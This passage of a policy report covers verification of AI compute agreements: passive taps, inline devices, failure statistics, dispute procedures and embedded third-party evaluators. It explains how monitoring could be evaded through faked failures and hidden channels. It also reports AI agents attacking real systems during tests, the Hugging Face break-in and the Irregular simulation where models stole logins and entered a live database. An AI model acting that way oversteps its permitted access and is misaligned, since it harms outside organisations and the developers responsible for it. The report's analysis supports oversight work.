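| Tap behind a passive splitter | Only by weakening the light | No | No | Yes, with false hashes |
| Inline device | Yes | Yes, any unprotected data passing through | Yes, if it can alter a program on its way to a server | Yes, also by inserting forbidden data into the traffic |
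| Software on the prover's servers | Yes | Yes, including stored data | Yes | Yes, also by planting files |
| Replay machines with no link to the cluster | No | No | No | Yes, with false verdicts |

To catch an inline device that edits traffic, Cankaya would have the prover put its own splitters before and after the device and compare the two signals. The prover should compare all the traffic instead of a sample. If the device altered 1,000 records out of a billion, a random check of a million records would miss every altered one about 37% of the time. A full comparison is practical at the edge of the site, but Cankaya considers the traffic between chips too large to capture completely, so an inline device there would be hard to supervise.

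### A thousand devices in the path of one run

In synchronous training, the chips exchange results after each step before any of them can start the next, so one broken link can hold up the whole run. Suppose a run depends on 1,000 inline devices that fail independently, and each works 99.99% of the time. The chance that all of them are working at a given moment is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

A 90-day run would lose about 8.6 days, even though each device is out of action for less than an hour a year.

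Short outages can be worse than this suggests, because the run may have to restart from its last checkpoint after each one. The 1,000 devices cause about 2.4 outages a day if each lasts an hour, but about 24 a day if each lasts six minutes. With a checkpoint every half hour, 24 outages would force the run to repeat roughly six hours of work every day, in addition to the time lost during the outages. Cankaya and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day.

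Adding a spare to each device greatly reduces downtime if the spare takes over instantly and fails independently of the original. If each is down 0.01% of the time, both are down at once only 0.000001% of the time (0.01% × 0.01%). The benefit is smaller if some outages affect both, for example because they share a power supply.

| Arrangement | Share of time that every link works | Time lost from a 90-day run |
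|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single devices | 90.5% | 8.6 days |
| 1,000 pairs that fail independently | 99.999% | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,000 pairs, with 1% of outages affecting both devices | 99.9% | 2.2 hours |
| 1,000 pairs, with 10% of outages affecting both devices | 99.0% | 21 hours |

Spares protect the prover against accidents, but a verifier that controls both devices in a pair can switch them both off. Spares also double the number of devices the prover has to inspect.

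Keeping inline devices out of the training network altogether is safer. Cankaya expects passive taps to be the better choice for traffic between chips and would use inline devices at the edge. If an edge device failed, a training run that already had its data could continue inside the site, but customers would notice the failure. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day from answering requests, which comes to about $78 million a day for a site with 200,000 GPUs.

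### What should happen when a device breaks

When an inline device breaks, the prover wants traffic to continue so that a verifier can't shut down the site with a device designed to fail. But if traffic continues, the prover could break the device deliberately and send out whatever it liked, so the verifier wants traffic to stop. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds.

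Even accidental failures would leave a large gap in monitoring at the edge. If 150 devices each worked 99.99% of the time, their outages would add up to about 650 minutes a month. If 100-gigabit-per-second links kept running unmonitored during those outages, they could carry about 490 terabytes.

One compromise is to stop traffic at the edge, where results leave the site, but let it continue inside, where a gap in the record is less serious because hidden results still have to leave the site. Spare devices at the edge would limit the disruption to the prover.

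The two sides could also install a *bypass*, a second path around the gateway, with a passive splitter on it. The splitter needs no electricity, so a separate tap behind it could keep hashing the traffic. The verifier would temporarily lose the gateway's protection against messages hidden in headers and timing, but would keep a record of the contents. Customers might have to reconnect, because the gateway changes details that each connection depends on.

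If the verifier won't accept a full-speed bypass, a slow one would at least let the prover control its machines and shut them down properly. Sending a one-terabyte model out through a one-megabit-per-second bypass would take 93 days.

Each side should have its own sensor on the bypass, so that neither can open it secretly. They could agree on a monthly allowance for its use. Once that is used up, the link would close until they have investigated.

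A cheating prover might send messages by faking failures, so Cankaya and colleagues propose that the gateway could add artificial failures that look real from outside. But this would give a dishonest verifier an excuse for sabotage. The researchers estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. Ten more would be hard to notice on any one day, because the daily total varies by about that much by chance. Over 30 days, the extra 300 would be more than five times the normal variation, as long as the underlying failure rate stayed the same.

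The prover could ask for a list of the artificial failures, but a cheating prover could use that list to filter them out and recover the hidden message. So the auditing environment would have to check the list and report only whether the gateway had followed it.

### Two monitoring tools that caused harm

Many organisations already let outside companies' monitoring software run deep inside their systems. In 2020, attackers exploited this by hiding a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring and managing computer systems. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that the updates were digitally signed and came from SolarWinds' own website. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

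The signature was genuine because the attackers had inserted their file before SolarWinds signed the update, according to CISA findings quoted by My TechDecisions. Customers who checked the signature would have learned that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that it was safe. The attackers didn't exploit every organisation that had installed the backdoor, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* notes. The others were still open to intrusion through it.

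CrowdStrike's 2024 failure was an accident. The company makes Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update meant to help Falcon's Windows version recognise new attack techniques. The main fault was a mismatch between 21 input fields and the 20 that another part of the software expected (The Hacker News, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, Falcon then read memory outside the permitted area and crashed the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

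TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that CrowdStrike's errors made more than 8 million computers restart repeatedly. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). An AI developer with similar software on every server could lose a training run even if its inspector were honest.

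### Limiting what the verifier can change

The most useful protection is read-only access. A tap behind a splitter can crash without taking down a server. If the verifier needs information from inside a server, the prover can export it with its own program, and the verifier can check the result through replay.

Updates to the verifier's devices should need both sides' signatures, and the prover should sign only after rebuilding the update from the published source code. Rebuilding could expose a file that someone added after the code was written, as happened at SolarWinds, but not a backdoor in the source code.

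The parties should also install updates in stages. If they start with ten of 1,000 devices, a fault like CrowdStrike's would disable only 1% of the devices. A fault that affects one device in 100 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first ten, so the next stage should include far more devices. The parties should never update a device and its spare at the same time. Staging offers little protection against a backdoor that stays inactive until someone uses it.

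The verifier also shouldn't be able to control its devices remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend cutting them off from the internet, partly so that the verifier can't easily send a command to many of them at once. This is less effective for an inline device at the edge, because the verifier could hide a command in a customer's request and a malicious device could then block traffic. A tap behind a splitter might recognise the same command but couldn't block traffic.

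Some proposals give the verifier more power. Under *offline licensing*, AI chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digital permit. A verifier that issues the permits could shut down the prover's chips by withholding them. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the prover issues the permits from a few known chips, and the verifier can monitor the approvals but can't veto them. They add that the prover should keep spare permit-issuing chips somewhere secure, in case someone sabotages the originals.

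### Answering a false accusation

Suppose the verifier produces a hash and claims it came from a forbidden file the prover sent out in March. The verifier's tap signs its hashes, but the verifier might be able to make the tap sign a false one later. The prover has its own copy of everything the tap sent and can point out that the hash isn't in it. But a guilty prover could have deleted the hash from its copy, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to believe.

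The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing on the record as they go. Every hour, for example, each could calculate

Rₜ = Hash(Rₜ₋₁ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hashes from that hour and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous hour's result. Once both sides sign Rₜ, neither can add or remove a hash without the other being able to prove it. If their results differ, they find out within an hour, while they can still examine the equipment.

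The tap could also send a false hash during the hour. The prover would notice when it recalculated the hash, but might struggle to convince anyone else. A third party could provide independent evidence by supplying a second tap, placed behind a splitter on the same link. If an inline device inserted forbidden data into the traffic, the hash would still be genuine, so the third party would need to record the traffic on both sides of the device.

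A mismatch can come from a hardware fault rather than cheating. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a prover could disguise cheating as a hardware failure, and an honest prover with a real fault could look just as suspicious. Cankaya argues that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But if the verifier excused every fault, the threat of being caught would deter much less cheating.

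Some accidents leave a recognisable trace. One wrong bit in a packet changes its hash completely, but a 1,500-byte packet has only 12,000 bits, so the auditing environment can flip each bit in turn and hash the result. If one of these hashes matches the disputed hash, the tap and the prover had versions that differ by a single bit, which makes a memory error much more likely than a forged record. If the hash itself was corrupted after the tap calculated it, it might differ from the correct one by only a bit or two, whereas the hashes of two different records typically differ in about half of their 256 bits.

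A cheat could still use these errors to send short messages, because choosing one bit out of 12,000 conveys more than 13 bits of information. The parties would therefore need to limit how many errors they accept. Before the agreement begins, they should also measure how often equipment fails by accident. A daily check of 3,200 records will produce about one false alarm a year if one record in a million fails by accident, but about one every three days if the rate is one in 10,000.

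### Letting someone else repeat the computation

If the parties dispute whether a computation was genuine, someone other than the accuser should repeat it. *OVIG* (2026) proposes an audit committee for a commercial version of this problem, in which a company pays an untrusted provider to train its model further. The committee has an odd number of members, which would prevent a tied vote.

A larger committee would make it harder for one dishonest member to convict an innocent prover. Suppose the verifier controls one member and each of the others has an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation. On a committee of three, the verifier needs one other member to make a mistake, which happens about 2% of the time. On a committee of five, it needs two, and the chance falls to about 0.06%. But every extra member that sees the prover's records could leak them.

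*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that might reduce this risk. During training, a separate program produces a hash-based record that any verifier can check with little computation and little loss of privacy. The method is meant to catch dishonest trainers, but an accused developer could also use it to get a second opinion. But the verifier needs the complete starting state of the run. This may be harmless if training starts from random weights, but if it starts from an existing secret model, the developer would have to reveal that model to the verifier.

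### Settling a dispute without full disclosure

The prover can't simply refuse to answer an accusation, because Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation. But it could insist on a procedure that reveals as little as possible:

1. The verifier names the disputed hash, the rule and the test that failed.
2. Both sides check that the hash is in their jointly signed record.
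3. The prover submits only the records needed for that test to the auditing environment, where each party's cluster repeats it.
4. The environment reports one of four results: a violation, no violation, faulty equipment or undecided.
5. If the result is undecided, the parties agree on one further test and how much it may reveal.

The report in step 4 carries at most two bits. A finding of "no violation" would close the case, so the verifier couldn't keep asking for more information about the same charge.

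Baker and colleagues outline a broader series of responses to unclear evidence. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely. If that failed, people, starting with the prover's own employees, could examine the prover's declarations directly. The verifier's staff would read the prover's code only as a last resort. They also mention that arms-control scholars recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to resolve misunderstandings.

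One proposal would let the verifier, in extreme cases, demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This could stop a dangerous violation, but it would also give a dishonest verifier a way to halt training without tampering with anything. The agreement could require someone other than the verifier to confirm the demand before a pause begins. The pause could then end automatically after a few days unless new evidence appeared.

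Some accusations would be much harder to answer. Baker and colleagues would also use power and temperature sensors, whose readings, unlike a hash, the prover can't recalculate. The prover could put its own sensors beside the verifier's, but the two sides might still disagree about what the readings mean. Other accusations could come from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, and the verifier might refuse to name its source. If the verifier accused the prover of running a secret data centre, records from the known sites couldn't disprove the charge.

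## Making a third-party inspector answerable

A rival state has reason to steal from a developer it inspects, or to accuse it falsely. An independent evaluator usually has less reason to do either, because it doesn't train frontier models and would lose its access if developers stopped trusting it. But an evaluator may work for several competitors at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its staff could learn more about each company than the other company knows.

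Sharing an evaluator doesn't automatically put a developer at greater risk. Suppose five developers each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one developer's secrets leak, but almost no chance that all five developers' secrets do. If the developers share one evaluator with the same 1% risk, there is a 1% chance that all five developers' secrets leak together. Each developer's own risk is 1% either way. Sharing would raise that risk if holding five developers' secrets in one place attracts better attackers, which seems likely, though a large evaluator could also afford better security than five small ones.

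A government could also put pressure on the evaluator. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the consulting firm is the security consultant for a supercomputer in Saudi Arabia, and that the US Department of Commerce has approved it for the role. Such an arrangement makes sense when the United States wants to know how a buyer uses American chips. But a site's owner would have to consider what the consultant might tell the US government, and a Chinese developer would probably refuse to admit one.

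### Rules for the people who go in

The best protection against both hackers and governments is for the evaluator to keep records off its own computers, where hackers could steal them or governments could seize them. Six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and OpenAI's rules for evaluators include a secure on-site environment.

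If the evaluator works on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see what it searches for and read its notes. A dishonest developer could then hide evidence before the evaluator got to it. The evaluator could keep its notes on a separate machine that stays in the building but that only the evaluator can unlock.

None of this controls what people remember, and Harack points out that nobody can check a human inspector byte by byte, as they could a program. The other protections therefore depend on choosing the right people and limiting what they can do with what they know.

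Vetting means checking inspectors' backgrounds for debts, hidden employers or links to an intelligence service. It works better against someone planted from the start than against an honest inspector who takes a bribe a year later. If the developer does the vetting and can reject anyone, it might reject the people most likely to find a problem. Reuters reports that experts already question the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. An agreement could let the developer reject a fixed number of inspectors without explanation and require evidence for any further rejections.

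Having inspectors work in pairs makes it harder for them to copy files. If 2% of inspectors would take a bribe, the chance that both members of a random pair would is 0.04%. This assumes that the two are independent. Inspectors from the same agency might have the same orders, so the members of each pair should come from different organisations.

A cooling-off period stops inspectors from joining a competitor straight after an inspection. It works because training methods lose value as other companies catch up. If a method is worth V₀ today and its value halves every h months, its value after t months is

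V = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If a secret loses half its value every six months, a competitor that hires the inspector after one year gets 25% of the original value, and after two years about 6%. But few good researchers would accept a two-year ban on such jobs without pay, and an inspector can sell a secret without changing jobs. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

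An evaluator can also assign separate staff to each client, so that nobody who sees one developer's code also works with its competitor. This is difficult for a nonprofit with few specialists. A manager who reviews all the reports may still see secrets from every client. Separating staff also makes the evaluator less able to notice when two developers have the same problem.

Separating the staff doesn't help if a competitor buys the whole organisation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new evaluators. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that bought an evaluator would get the people who had studied its competitors. Contracts should require evaluators to warn their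 clients before a sale and to keep client records out of the deal.

### Who pays the evaluator

Conflicts of interest can affect the inspected developer and everyone else in opposite ways. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer it assesses.

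People usually worry that an evaluator will go easy on a business partner, but the partner's competitors would worry that the evaluator might share their inspection results with the partner. If Accenture offered to inspect another developer, that developer would want to know whether anyone in the joint group could see the results. A rule that covers only the evaluator's relationship with the company it inspects would miss this conflict, so evaluators should also disclose their business with that company's competitors.

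Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That rule is easy to check, but payment is harder to settle. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while the nonprofits it has discussed pilots with would use their own money. METR didn't accept payment from OpenAI for an investigation in the summer of 2026, but it did use about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The access was useful for the work and gave METR no cash, so it is probably a weaker conflict of interest than a consulting contract.

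### What evaluators can see and publish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of an investigation that took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data after they raised questions and pointed out gaps.

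OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The team couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure itself, but it could ask for more, and OpenAI gave it over a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

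OpenAI had much tighter control over what METR published. It could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of what was missing, and it reported that OpenAI hadn't.

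These terms protected OpenAI's secrets quite well in the published report, but they didn't stop the three investigators from remembering what they had read. METR also admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This pressure gives the developer some protection against a careless accusation, but it also gives outsiders a reason to wonder how freely the evaluator could write.

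In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to use independent auditors or evaluators. These evaluators mostly study how models behave and the safeguards around them rather than check claims about computing, but they are the closest existing example of outsiders working among a developer's secrets.

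| Arrangement | People and time | Main limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people for six days | Seven agreed questions; no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
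| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | No internal Slack messages; restrictions on talking to staff | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's ban on seeing the model's architecture is especially relevant to the prover's problem because an architecture can be a valuable secret and still be short enough to memorise. The only sure way to keep an inspector from learning it is not to show it, but then the inspector can't answer questions that depend on it. Reuters describes disputes of this kind, in which the information a company most wants to protect is also relevant to how risky its model is.

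Reuters also reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though their reports may be redacted. The third level adds access like an employee's, which only METR has so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Levels like these let a developer test an evaluator with less valuable secrets first, although an evaluator that planned to steal could behave well until it reached the top level.

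OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. OpenAI can give its evaluators source code and training data, but only what a particular study needs.

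### Conversations with staff

A developer's employees can reveal a secret by accident, and an evaluator can misunderstand what they say. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This sensibly protects OpenAI from false accusations based on a casual remark. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can't suppress a claim without readers learning that something is missing.

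The limits on which employees can talk to evaluators are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the access falls well short of what Altman promised in September.

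These rules reduce accidental leaks, but they also show the developer which employees want to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees need to know in advance what they can tell an evaluator. An agreement could list subjects staff can discuss freely and give them a confidential contact for anything else.

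An honest evaluator's findings could also end up in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer facing such a lawsuit may worry that a court will demand an evaluator's private notes. This worry may be part of why Anthropic keeps legally privileged information from METR, since sharing legal advice with outsiders can weaken the privilege. The parties can't promise to ignore a court order, but they should decide in advance how long the evaluator keeps its notes and what it does if a court asks for them.

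### When an honest evaluator makes a mistake

An evaluator can harm a developer without intending to. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release, built a simulation in which a model had to help a malicious employee break into a fictional company's database. The model was supposed to attack only machines inside the simulation.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test environment had internet access by mistake, and that the fictional company's name matched a real web address that Irregular's background check had missed. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, stole login details and got into its live database.

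Several developers had used the same test. Anthropic disclosed the problem at the end of July. The next week Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI had a similar case, and says its model used a basic security weakness and didn't need a sophisticated escape from the test environment.

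Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone broke into its customers' systems or leaked their data. This is reassuring for a developer worried about theft, but it comes from Irregular's own investigation, which was not yet finished. Irregular also argues that because the cases came from one test, they were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He is right from the developers' point of view, since each had to explain why its own model had attacked somebody.

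The mistake was also hard to notice. Irregular says such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after the model had taken hundreds of turns. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations would have only a 39% chance of seeing even one incident:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

An evaluator with several clients runs more simulations, so it has a better chance of spotting a rare fault. But sharing an evaluator also means the same fault can affect every client.

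Since the incident, Irregular has disabled the test, started checking more model actions by hand and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It also plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Its usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves little time for this, so developers may have to accept slower tests. Where developers control the machines running the model, they could also limit network access themselves, so that a mistake by the evaluator alone wouldn't connect the model to the internet.

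Irregular waited to publish its account until the relevant customers had commented publicly, and the account doesn't name them. That respects their confidentiality, but a developer that depends on the same evaluator would want a private warning much sooner. Contracts should require the evaluator to report a serious fault to every affected client immediately, without revealing other clients' secrets.

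### What liability and insurance can do

An evaluator, unlike most foreign governments, is an organisation that a developer can usually sue. *Liability* rules decide who has to pay for damage, and they give the evaluator a reason to be careful. But the threat is weak if the developer can't prove where a leak came from or if the evaluator has little money. Let L be the developer's loss, q the chance that it can prove the evaluator was responsible, and A the most that the evaluator can pay. The evaluator's expected payment is

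q × min(L, A)

Suppose a stolen method costs the developer $500 million, the chance of proving who leaked it is 20%, and the evaluator can pay at most $50 million. The expected payment is $10 million, only 2% of the loss. Even an evaluator that could pay for the whole loss would expect to pay $100 million. Raising the damages fivefold would make the expected payment equal the loss, but few evaluators could pay $2.5 billion.

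Insurance raises the amount available for compensation. If the evaluator had a $500 million policy, the developer in the example could recover its whole loss if it proved its case. But the evaluator would then have less to lose from a leak, unless it had to pay part of each claim or faced higher premiums for poor security. The insurer would also have a reason to check the evaluator's security before selling the policy. Insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so the parties should check that the policy covers theft by a single dishonest employee. Alvarez & Marsal treats liability, accreditation and conflicts of interest as open questions for third-party oversight, and acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the answers.

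The developer could also get better evidence of who leaked a document by giving each inspector a copy with small, harmless differences, such as the order of items in a list. Three such differences, each with two versions, are enough to distinguish eight people. If a copy turned up at a competitor, the developer would know whose it was. But this wouldn't identify someone who had memorised the idea and described it in their own words.

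Criminal penalties can deter an inspector who has little money, since insurance can't cover a prison sentence. They are less useful against an agent who can return to a country that won't extradite.

Legal remedies work best for damage that has a clear price. If an evaluator's device stops a training run for two days, the developer can calculate the cost and buy more computing time. Money can also make up for some of the business lost to a false accusation, although a published correction may not reach everyone who read the accusation.

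If a training method is stolen, a court can award damages and order a competitor to delete the files and stop using the method. But it can't make engineers forget an idea, and its order may have no effect in another country.
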